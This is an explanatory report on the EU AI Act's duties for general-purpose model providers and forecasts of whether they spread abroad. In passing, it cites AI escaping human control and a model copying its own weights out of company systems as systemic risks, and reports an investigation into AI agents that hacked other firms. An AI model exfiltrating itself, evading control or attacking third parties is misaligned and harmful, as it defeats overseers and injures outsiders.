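# Did the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models become the global template? Forecasts of a Brussels effect and what other governments did

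## The EU rules for general-purpose AI models and what a Brussels effect is

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has taken effect in stages. Much of it regulates particular uses of AI. It bans some practices, sets conditions for others and requires chatbot companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine. One chapter covers the companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that can perform many different tasks and that other firms can build into many products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

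Before the Act passed, many officials and scholars expected it to shape AI rules well beyond Europe, as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2018, had done for personal data. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this kind of spread the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and wrote a book about it in 2020. In 2019, both Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, and Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, called for a GDPR for AI, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), a study of the draft law. Many of the forecasts, and many of the foreign laws that people call copies, concern the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, border control and law enforcement, which are separate from its rules for models.

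### The duties of every model provider

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the model rules through its AI Office. The rules bind "providers", meaning anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether for money or for free. According to the Commission's published answers on the Act, a company that only buys licences for its staff is not a provider.

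Every provider has four duties, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 53* page in July 2026. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems the documents they need to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal obligations. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting rights holders' notices that their works are reserved. It must also publish a summary of its training content, using the AI Office's template. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

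Developers have to publish only the training summary. The rest of the documentation goes to regulators or business customers, or stays in the company's files, so outsiders have little evidence of how well a developer complies.

Developers who release a model openly get a partial exemption. They do not have to meet either documentation duty or appoint a representative if the licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model without paying, and they publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) along with information on architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The Commission reasons that open weights do not reveal what data went into the model. The exemption does not apply to the most capable models.

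### Systemic-risk models and training compute

Those most capable models are "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the Act's language, or systemic-risk models for short. Their providers owe everything described so far and four things more, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
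- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from developing the model, selling it or using it.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure behind it, against cyberattack.

Systemic risk means the risk of harm on a large scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples AI that helps someone carry out a cyberattack or a chemical, biological or nuclear attack, AI that escapes human control, manipulation of people on a harmful scale, and threats to fundamental rights. In the Commission's reading, the duty to report serious incidents covers harm to people and also serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights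 out of the company's systems.

Whether a model belongs in this tier depends first on its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Act's definition of a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers"; a typical example is adding or multiplying two such numbers. Training compute is a total, although engineers use almost the same abbreviation for operations per second, which is a measure of speed.

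According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model counts as having "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, unless its provider shows otherwise. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, while ten thousand such chips working together with no loss of efficiency would take under twelve days.

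A regulator can use a threshold based on computing power because developers know early how much they will need. They have to plan and pay for it before training starts, and the Commission expects them to estimate the total before any large pre-training run (the long first phase of training). They may calculate the total from the model's architecture or from the hardware used. It includes operations used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. Once a model passes the threshold, or its developer knows that it will, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission.

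Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the Act allows for mistakes in both directions. A provider above the threshold can try to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Good safety measures don't count towards this case, because the Commission considers that they make a systemic risk acceptable but don't remove it. The extra duties apply until the Commission accepts the provider's case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Its criteria include capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. It can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

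The Commission's guidelines use a much lower figure, 10^23 operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The figure applies to models that generate language or turn text into images or video, and is roughly the amount of computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. It is only an indication, and the Commission allows exceptions above and below it.

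The Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if they are released under different names. Models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A "new" model launched in 2026 may therefore legally count as an older one and have until the 2027 deadline. This can make compliance hard for outsiders to check, because the developer may be the only one with the technical details needed to tell which models are new.

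### The Code of Practice

The articles are short and leave out much of the detail. For example, they require "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", which leaves most of a security team's questions unanswered. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides the detail. Independent experts wrote it in a process that involved companies and other interested parties.

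The Code of Practice has three chapters. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form for recording the information the Act requires about a model, including an estimate of the energy used. The Copyright chapter offers practical ways to set up the copyright policy. Both chapters are for all providers and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter is for the few companies with systemic-risk models and corresponds to Article 55. It describes practices for managing the risks of the most advanced models, such as risks from their ability to act autonomously, and contains a commitment on incident reporting.

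Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as one that signs. A signatory can prove that it has met them by pointing to its adherence to the Code, which the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged adequate for the purpose. A company that does not sign has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and wait for the Commission to assess them. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. A company can also sign only part of the Code, as xAI did with the safety chapter, but it must then prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in another way.

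According to *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Code creates no new obligations, and even signatories that follow it fully get no legal presumption that they conform to the Act. Only a harmonised standard, a formal European technical standard written at the Commission's request, would give them that presumption, and only for the duties it covers. The Code fills the gap until such a standard exists. The Commission intends to consider updating the Code at least every two years.

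### When the duties and the powers began

The duties for model providers applied from 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. During that year it held technical discussions with developers and said it would regard signatories who had not yet put the whole Code into practice as acting in good faith. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it.

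The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3 percent figure applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Sales in America or Asia count towards turnover.

Amendments in 2026 left this timetable in place but postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

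The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title might suggest. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, would not name the recipients. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

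By December 2026 the model rules had applied to companies for sixteen months and been enforceable for four, so developers outside Europe who were deciding that year how seriously to take the Act had very little enforcement to judge by. Some doubt that the AI Office will be able to enforce the rules strictly. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

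### De facto and de jure effects

A Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term for any such spread, whether or not market forces drive it, and treat it as a matter of degree. They distinguish two forms.

A *de facto* effect occurs when companies follow an EU rule in markets where no law requires it. When the EU adopts a strict rule, an international company must first decide whether to stay in the European market. If it stays, it can sell a compliant version in the EU and another version elsewhere, which is called differentiation, or sell the compliant version everywhere. If the EU rule leads it to sell the compliant version everywhere, customers outside the EU get the benefits and drawbacks of a law that their own legislators did not pass. The choice depends on market size and the cost of keeping two versions, among other conditions.

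A *de jure* effect occurs when another government adopts a rule because of the EU's rule. That government may admire the European text and borrow it, or it may want easier trade with Europe. Companies in that country must then obey a domestic law, whatever they did before.

The GDPR is the standard example of both. It gives people the right to have a company erase their data and the right to take it elsewhere. Neither right protects an American who uses an American website. Yet a 2019 Princeton thesis by Jeremy Colvin, cited by Siegmann and Anderljung, found that 58 percent of popular websites offered both rights to users in the United States. It seems many companies found it easier to run one privacy system for everybody than two. But the GDPR may not be the only reason, since some websites may have been preparing for California's privacy law, which passed in 2018 and was due to take effect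 in 2020.

On the de jure side, the privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf counted six countries that had adopted rules similar to the GDPR within a few years, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand. Japan had a concrete reason to do so, because the EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it has formally found adequate. Japan received such a finding after it raised its standards. California's privacy law also resembles the GDPR. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives citizens GDPR-like protection against companies, but none against the state.

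Even in this favourite example, the cause is disputed. European data protection law had been spreading since the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, but some scholars credit Convention 108, a 1981 treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. The treaty came before the directive and influenced it, so a country whose privacy law looks European may have taken it from either. Siegmann and Anderljung add that in AI policy it is hard to tell a government that follows the EU from one that is responding to the same problem at the same time. Similar wording in two laws is therefore a reason to look for a link, but it does not prove one.

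The GDPR may also have spread more easily than rules for AI models would. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively conclude that a good part of its de facto effect came from features peculiar to data protection. A company has to decide how to handle personal data early in designing a product, which makes separate versions expensive. They also describe the GDPR as applying to any entity that handles EU citizens' data, whereas they expected the AI Act to apply only to companies that put products on the EU market. And they doubted that the Act would offer anything like the adequacy finding that influenced Japan. The draft they studied had no separate duties for general-purpose models. The final Act added such duties but still tied them to the EU market.

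### What the Act reaches directly

The Act binds foreign companies, but this is not in itself a Brussels effect. The model rules apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. Offering the model for free is enough. So is building it into the developer's own product and selling that product in the EU, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes, and the rules may even cover a developer that sells its model only outside the EU, to a customer who builds it into another system. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also cover a model used inside a company if the internal processes are essential to a product or service the company provides to others, or if the model affects the rights of people in the EU.

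An American company that obeys the Act for its European users is complying with a law that binds it, just as a German carmaker obeys American safety rules for the cars it sells in Ohio. That alone is not a Brussels effect, and neither is signing the Code of Practice, which is one way of complying with the Act. If the company also gives customers in Texas the documentation that the Act entitles only its European customers to, and does so because of the Act, that is a de facto Brussels effect. If Texas then passes a law modelled on Article 53, that is a de jure effect, and from then on the company is obeying Texas law there.

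The extent of the Act's direct reach is not settled. In October 2026 the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such cases. If its direct reach is wider, less of what American companies do can count as voluntary.

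Many of the Act's duties attach to the model itself, and a developer usually trains one model for the whole world, a complication that privacy law mostly lacks. The developer tests that model once, protects one set of weights, probably on servers outside Europe, and posts a training summary that people anywhere can read. People outside Europe therefore get some of the benefit without the company deciding to extend it to them. Under Siegmann and Anderljung's definition, selling the same compliant model everywhere still counts as a de facto effect, provided the model complies because of the EU rule. But where a separate European version was never practical, worldwide compliance is little evidence of the company's willingness to follow EU rules elsewhere. Conduct that the company could have limited to Europe, such as providing the documentation to customers in Texas, is better evidence.

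## What was forecast, and what would count as a hit

Politicians were predicting that Europe's AI rules would spread before any such rules existed. When von der Leyen and Merkel called for a GDPR for AI in 2019, the Commission had not yet proposed a law. Siegmann and Anderljung recount that in February 2020 the Commission wrote that many countries had aligned their privacy laws with the EU's, and that the EU should promote its wider digital model abroad to repeat that success. Such statements express a hope, and they become forecasts only when someone explains why an American company would obey European rules in America, or why another parliament would copy them.

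### Bradford's theory

Anu Bradford's theory supplies that account for companies. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists the five conditions under which she expects companies to follow EU rules worldwide:

- The EU market is large enough that companies want to be in it.
- The EU has the capacity to write demanding rules and enforce them.
- Its rules are stricter than other countries', so a product that satisfies them will probably satisfy the others too.
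- The thing regulated is inelastic, meaning that regulation does not drive much of the demand away.
- The product is non-divisible: for technical or economic reasons, the company cannot sensibly make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

Almada describes the fourth condition in terms of demand, while the political scientist Ben Crum describes it as producers' limited ability to move their business out of the EU's reach.

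In this theory, new laws come after companies have changed their behavior. A company that follows the EU rule everywhere is at a disadvantage against local rivals that don't, so it has a reason to ask its own government to impose the rule on them too.

### Engler's forecast of a limited effect

In June 2022 Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, applied this kind of reasoning to each provision of the draft Act and predicted a limited Brussels effect. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, he defined that effect narrowly, as the EU setting a world standard alone through the pull of its 450 million consumers.

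He expected a clear effect for AI inside physical products, such as medical devices and industrial machines, because a second production line is expensive. But he thought Europe would share control of the detailed standards with foreign manufacturers, international standards bodies and other governments. He expected the effect on AI in services such as hiring to depend on how the software is built. LinkedIn, for example, would struggle to separate a European recommendation algorithm from the rest of its connected network, but a firm that builds a new hiring model for each client can follow the EU rules only for its European clients. He also expected websites everywhere to label their chatbots, since a label costs almost nothing, but thought that phone apps already made for particular countries might not.

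Engler expected the Act to have only a moderate influence on international regulation, except for online platforms. He called predictions about how companies would react "quite risky". His article did not cover general-purpose models.

### Siegmann and Anderljung on companies

Two months later, Charlotte Siegmann, an economics researcher at Oxford, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI reached a more confident conclusion about the same draft. They thought both a de facto and a de jure effect were likely for parts of the Act, though they called their conclusions tentative and gave no numerical probabilities. They also reworked Bradford's conditions, which they found too coarse.

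"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" replaces Bradford's condition of market size with a broader one, favourable market properties. It estimates the EU's share of the world AI market at no less than 15 percent, after comparing figures for AI spending, software sales and GDP. Industry structure also matters, because EU rules can spread only through companies that sell both inside and outside the EU. The EU's chemicals rules spread because the industry is global, but its metals rules did not, because most metal firms sell within one region. Having a few large firms in a market also helps, since each can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. The AI industry looked favourable on all these counts, but many of the high-risk uses listed in the draft did not. For example, governments buy the AI used in border control and courts, often from local suppliers.

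A Brussels effect requires the EU to be stricter than other jurisdictions on at least some points. Siegmann and Anderljung expected it to be stricter than the United States, where rules on risks to consumers and the environment had been looser than Europe's since about the 1990s.

Regulatory capacity covers expertise, coherent rules, the power to punish and the advantage of moving first. They had doubts about enforcement. European authorities had issued 990 GDPR fines and penalties by the end of 2021, but a report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 98 percent of the major cases referred to Ireland, where several of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved. Weak enforcement undermines a de facto effect, since a company that can ignore a rule in Europe has no compliant product to sell elsewhere.

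Demand is less elastic inside the EU than outside it. Europeans will not emigrate to avoid the EU's rules, so a company can pass on some of its compliance costs and stay in the market. Customers elsewhere can buy from a competitor that ignores the rules. They will choose the compliant product only if it is about as good and as cheap, or if they take EU compliance as a sign of quality.

The last condition, the cost of differentiation, depends largely on how early in production the two versions have to diverge. If a rule affects the training data or the training method, the company has to "fork" early and maintain two expensive systems. If the company can comply by adding a filter or a notice at the end, a separate European version is cheap. Tesla, for example, used a software update to limit some Autopilot functions in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

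If a company finds Europe still profitable under the new rule and stays, it has already paid the fixed costs of compliance, such as setting up a risk team, and only has to compare its profits outside Europe. It will sell the compliant version everywhere if

*R*c − *V*c > *R*n − *V*n − *F* − *D*

On the left, *R*c is the revenue outside the EU from the compliant version, and *V*c is the compliance cost of each additional market or customer. On the right, *R*n and *V*n are the same quantities for a separate non-EU version, *F* is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with that version, and *D* is the cost of maintaining two versions.

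Suppose a developer would earn €1,000 million abroad with a separate version and €990 million with the compliant one, which adds €5 million a year in staff costs. Suppose also that other countries have no rules of their own, so *V*n and *F* are zero. If a second version means training and running another model for €50 million, the developer makes €985 million by selling only the compliant version and €950 million by keeping two, so the EU rule spreads. If the second version only needs a setting that costs €1 million, the developer makes €999 million by keeping two, and the rule stays in Europe. The formula assumes that a product that complies with EU law complies with every other law. If another country passes an incompatible rule, the developer may need two versions whatever they cost.

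Siegmann and Anderljung also thought that, of the draft's requirements for high-risk systems, those on risk management, documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were the most likely to spread beyond the EU. A company that has set up a risk management process will often use it worldwide, because most of the cost is in setting it up. Once it has written the documentation, it may as well give it to customers elsewhere, since some will appreciate it and few will object. Requirements on training data might spread too, unless they forced companies to train on European data, because each region would then need its own model.

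They saw a complication in risk management. If a company finds a fault in its European product, an American court may conclude that it should have known about the same fault in America. That risk could lead the company to fix the fault everywhere, or to keep its products and risk teams separate so that findings in Europe do not apply elsewhere.

### How far the 2022 forecasts apply to models

The 2022 draft had no duties for general-purpose models, so using these forecasts to judge the final model rules extends them to rules the draft did not contain. Siegmann and Anderljung did discuss "foundation models", the usual term for such models at the time. In their summary table, they called a de facto effect "likely for some" of these models. They said this would depend on how large the market for high-risk uses became, whether the final Act covered general-purpose systems, and whether compliance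 required changes as early as pre-training.

Siegmann and Anderljung asked whether general-purpose models would come to meet the EU's requirements for high-risk uses. A hiring company, for example, might need a compliant model to build its own compliant product, and demand one by contract. Two governments had proposed different rules for general-purpose systems while chairing the negotiations. In November 2021 Slovenia suggested leaving these systems out unless their makers intended them for high-risk uses. In May 2022 France suggested applying some of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that others might put to high-risk uses. Siegmann and Anderljung found a Brussels effect plausible for some large companies' systems if something like the French text became law. But they noted that a developer might avoid the requirements by banning high-risk uses, as OpenAI's terms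 for its GPT-3 model already did for decisions about credit, jobs and housing.

The final Act instead set duties that apply to a model however customers use it. This makes a de facto effect easier to imagine, because a developer can't avoid Articles 53 and 55 by changing its terms of use. The duties include documentation, risk assessment and cybersecurity, so they resemble the ones Siegmann and Anderljung expected to spread most readily. Their reasoning is therefore relevant, although they never made a forecast about these articles.

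### Four routes into other countries' laws

For the de jure effect, Siegmann and Anderljung described four channels.

In the blueprint channel, a government copies the EU rule because it thinks the rule will serve its own aims. It may do so before or after seeing whether the rule works. They expected this channel to matter most, because the EU was moving early and promoting its approach. They found European language about "trustworthy AI" in other countries' strategies, including those of Singapore and New Zealand. But shared language is weak evidence of influence, since even among EU members, only five of the 17 national AI strategies published between the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and its 2020 white paper used the phrase.

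The multilateral channel runs through international bodies and negotiations. The EU has long had influence in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes technical standards. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU might have less influence over AI standards, because the United States and China had begun to treat these as a national security issue.

The de facto channel is the lobbying that Bradford described. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies would probably lobby in this way, but found only one clear case in which such lobbying had spread an EU rule beyond the EU. European companies subject to an EU environmental management scheme joined the green movement in promoting it, and the ISO adopted a standard based on it in 1996. After the GDPR, senior figures at Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft called for an American privacy law, but it was unclear how much lobbying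 followed.

In the conditionality channel, the EU offers a country easier access to its market, or threatens to restrict access, depending on that country's laws. Siegmann and Anderljung called this channel "currently implausible" for AI because they expected the Act to lack both the GDPR's wide reach and anything like its adequacy findings. But elsewhere in the study, they said they remained unsure how much the channel would matter.

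Siegmann and Anderljung thought copying was most likely in places smaller than the United States and China that need to stay compatible with the EU and have no large AI companies to object. They thought China was more likely to copy than the United States because it had often borrowed from EU law, though it had already begun writing its own AI rules. Within the United States, they thought states, above all California, were much more likely to copy than the federal government. Reforms in California, Massachusetts and Maine had cited EU chemicals law. If states did pass strict AI laws, they expected many companies to fight them at first and then ask Congress for something similar, so that competitors in other states would not have an advantage.

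They considered a "Washington effect", the spread of American federal rules to other countries, unlikely. They did not expect American law to be the strictest, and companies adopt the strictest rule they face as their global policy.

### Where Engler and Anderljung disagreed

Engler and Anderljung discussed their forecasts at an online event in November 2022, and the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung published the discussion as *Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"*. Anderljung wondered whether they agreed on the facts and differed only in how to sum them up. That was nearly true for medical devices. Both expected manufacturers to avoid making two versions of a device, but Engler hesitated to say that the EU was setting the rules by itself, because American firms already had a strong voice in European device standards. He called the question one of definition.

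Anderljung and Engler disagreed more sharply about foundation models. Anderljung thought it plausible that these would eventually need their own rules, because a weakness in one model, such as poor cybersecurity, can affect every product built on it. He thought the latest proposal from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, was a step in the right direction. Engler called it "deeply confused", saying it did not define the models properly and treated their existence as a danger when the harm lay in how people used them. He wanted the company that decides on a risky use to carry most of the responsibility, and the model's developer to supply the information that company needs. He also opposed regulating the release of open-source models.

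This dispute about what the law should say also matters for a forecast, because if other governments share Engler's view, they may copy the EU's rules for high-risk uses without regulating the models themselves. Anderljung expected countries such as Britain and Canada to want to look different from the EU while keeping their requirements compatible with it. Both men thought the EU should take its time rather than rush to gain the advantage of being first.

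### Forecasts made with the model rules in view

Bradford turned to AI in her 2023 book *Digital Empires*. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) quotes her as writing that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect" and reports her view that the Act had the potential to shape AI's development globally. She expected the EU's rights-based approach to prevail over the American one among democracies, while China's gained ground elsewhere. Crum points out that she wrote before the Act was final and that the book does not mention ChatGPT or any other large language model. Her forecast is therefore about the Act in general.

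In December 2023 the EU's institutions agreed on a text that included the systemic-risk tier. Two months later, Almada and Radu (2024) assessed the Act against Bradford's conditions in *The Brussels Side-Effect*. They concluded that it would have a limited effect overall, but that systemic-risk models were among the parts where an effect was more likely. The rules for these models were stricter than other countries' practice at the time. They were also harder to avoid than the high-risk rules, because a company can often declare that its system is not high-risk, while the systemic-risk label depends on a computing threshold or a Commission decision. And because few companies can afford to train such models and many others build on them, even a large developer might find a separate European version too expensive.

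Almada and Radu considered a de facto effect more likely than a de jure one, and had reservations about both. The EU can pass laws only on subjects its members have assigned to it, and protecting fundamental rights is not in itself one of them. It therefore based the Act on its power over the single market and modelled it on product safety law. Safety engineers measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. This works poorly when a harm to rights is hard to quantify or builds up from many small intrusions. If companies and governments elsewhere adopt the Act's approach, they may adopt this weakness too, and people may take compliance as proof that their rights are safe. This is the "side-effect" in the paper's title. Other governments don't have the EU's legal constraint and could write better laws, but those short of technical expertise might copy the EU's anyway.

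When the Council approved the Act in the spring of 2024, it said the law "can set a global standard for AI regulation". By March 2025 Almada, now writing alone, expected the Act to be influential but less so than the GDPR. One obstacle he saw was friction, because many countries lack the experts to apply rules like those for general-purpose models, even if they want them. The other was resistance from companies that find the rules burdensome and from governments that want to make their own or follow another ally. He expected more approaches to appear in the following years.

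In an early count after Donald Trump's return to office, Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), found few countries copying the EU's AI Act. Only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and neither had finished. Peru had two laws that echoed the EU's, but analysts doubted that it could enforce them. She described Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan as taking a lighter approach. Norway was adopting the Act, but it already adopts much of the EU's market law, so its decision is weak evidence of the Act's appeal elsewhere.

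Bologa blamed the Act's complexity, the costs it imposes on companies before they launch a product, and the EU's decision to move ahead of international talks. She thought a scandal, such as a death caused by a self-driving vehicle, might still lead governments to turn to a ready-made law, or that a few technology giants might build everything to EU specifications. Her count covers the whole Act, so it is weaker evidence about the rules for general-purpose models, which a country could copy on their own or leave out of a law that otherwise follows the EU's.

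In August 2025 Crum offered a different expectation, based on a theory called experimentalist governance, in which governments facing the same uncertain problem try different solutions, watch each other and borrow what seems to work. No one sets the rules for everybody, and the EU learns from others as much as they learn from it. On this view, laws may grow more alike without Brussels being the source. Crum also cites two harsher sceptics: Ugo Pagallo, who doubted that such an ambiguous law would have much influence before the technology overtook it, and Asress Gikay, who argued that over-regulation might leave the EU behind.

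A correct forecast from 2025 deserves less credit than a correct earlier one, because forecasters could by then see Trump's hostility to EU technology rules and the first foreign AI laws.

### Ten claims to test

Most of these forecasts are too vague to score. The list below restates them as claims about the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, with what would count as a hit for each. Some of the claims contradict each other.

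1. **Some developers will follow the EU's model rules outside the EU because of those rules.** Siegmann and Anderljung thought this likely for some models, and Almada and Radu thought it more likely for systemic-risk models than for most of what the Act covers. A hit needs conduct that a company could have limited to Europe, and evidence that the EU rule caused it.
2. **Documentation, risk management and cybersecurity will travel best.** This extends what Siegmann and Anderljung said about high-risk systems. It is a hit if companies extend these duties to the rest of the world more readily than the others.
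3. **Companies will spread the model rules more than governments will.** This is Almada and Radu's view. It is a hit if there is more evidence of a de facto effect than of copying by legislators.
4. **The Act will set the global standard.** The Council said only that it could, and gave no number of countries. A reasonable bar is that most of the major governments that regulate general-purpose models take their main duties from the EU.
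5. **Smaller countries that need compatibility with the EU will copy first, and China will copy more readily than the US government.** Siegmann and Anderljung's reasons were trade and past habit. A hit requires actual copying in such countries. If nobody copies, there is no order to observe.
6. **Congress will not copy the model rules, but American states may, above all California.** The first half is a hit if no federal law draws on the EU's. The second needs a state provision that came from Europe, since a strict state law could have other origins.
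7. **Once states have strict laws, AI companies will ask Congress for similar ones.** A hit needs companies to support comparable federal duties. Support for a federal law that merely cancels the state laws would be a miss.
8. **There will be no Washington effect.** It is a hit if American federal rules for models do not become the pattern for other countries. A state law that did so would be a "California effect", which Siegmann and Anderljung did not rule out.
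9. **The EU will not get its model rules copied by attaching conditions to trade or market access.** One government that adopted them in return for such access would make this a miss.
10. **Few governments will copy, and ideas will move in several directions.** This combines Engler's modest expectations, Bologa's count and Crum's theory. It is a hit if the similarities between laws come mostly from shared sources or from mutual borrowing.

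### Four verdicts and the evidence for copying

Claims about governments depend on where particular provisions came from, so this report uses four verdicts. A provision is *copied* if lawmakers took it from the EU, and *parallel* if it resembles the EU rule but came from another source. An EU rule is *rejected* if lawmakers considered it, or had it available, and did not adopt it. The verdict is *undetermined* if the evidence does not show which of these applies. Each provision is judged separately because a law can copy one EU duty, reject another and include a third duty that came from elsewhere.

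Four kinds of evidence bear on copying. The first is the order of dates, since nobody can copy a rule that does not yet exist. The relevant date may be that of a draft, because Siegmann and Anderljung note that governments abroad discussed the AI Act long before it passed. Dates are better for ruling out copying than for proving it. A 2018 California law requires some bots to identify themselves, so Siegmann and Anderljung would credit California rather than the EU if other countries adopted such a rule.

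Shared wording is stronger evidence of EU influence, unless both texts drew on the same earlier source. Almada points out that the Act's definition of an AI system draws on one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Another country with the same definition may have taken it from the OECD.

Officials and lawmakers sometimes acknowledge that EU rules influenced their own. A former Chinese vice-minister of commerce said that China had borrowed from European competition law for its own. This is good evidence of influence, though perhaps not on any particular provision. The lawmaker in charge of a Brazilian AI bill named the EU's efforts as its main inspiration, although Siegmann and Anderljung describe the bill as relying on existing regulators and being much less comprehensive than the EU's draft. The absence of such a statement proves little either way, since an American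 legislator would gain few votes by crediting the EU.

The strongest evidence of copying is a distinctive feature that had previously appeared only in the EU's rules. Any legislature worried about dangerous models might require safety tests, but it is much less likely to arrive independently at a two-week deadline for notifying the government after a model passes 10^25 training operations. A later rule with a similar purpose therefore counts as copied only if there is also a distinctive shared feature, a specific acknowledgement of the EU's influence, or close wording with no common source.

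Judging company practice takes the same care. A developer that published a safety framework before the EU required one did not get the idea from the Act, although the Act may have led the developer to add to the framework or to keep it.

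## Whether developers apply the EU rules outside the EU

Bradford's condition of non-divisibility, that a separate European version must be impractical, holds for some of the model duties much more than for others.

### Which duties a developer could keep in Europe

| Duty | What a Europe-only version would take | Easy to confine? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Launching elsewhere before testing, or training a second model | No |
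| Protect the weights | Keeping a less secure copy outside Europe | No |
| Copyright policy | Training a second model on data that rights holders have reserved | No |
| Mitigate systemic risks | Retraining the model, or switching filters off by region | Partly |
| Documentation for authorities | Sending it only to the AI Office | Yes |
| Documentation for customers | Sending it only to European customers | Yes |
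| Training summary | Publishing it only for models sold in Europe | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Reporting them only to the AI Office | Yes |

A developer that sells the same model in the EU and the United States has already run the tests that Article 55 requires by the time the model reaches American customers. Its security measures have to cover servers outside the EU too, because a thief could steal the same weights from a poorly protected server in Texas. A copyright policy is also hard to limit to the EU when it determines which web pages go into the training data.

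Some risk mitigations are easier to limit to Europe than others. Safety training changes the model itself, but a filter that blocks requests for help with pathogens runs alongside the model, and a company could switch it off for users outside Europe. The company would have little reason to do so, because the danger is no smaller there.

A company can easily limit its paperwork to European customers. If it also sends the paperwork to customers elsewhere because of the Act, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected, that is better evidence of a Brussels effect than worldwide testing.

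### Who signed the Code of Practice

The European Commission named the first signatories of the Code of Practice on 1 August 2025. *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, 2025) puts their number at about 26. A later list on the Commission's website has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and the Commission does not explain the difference. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

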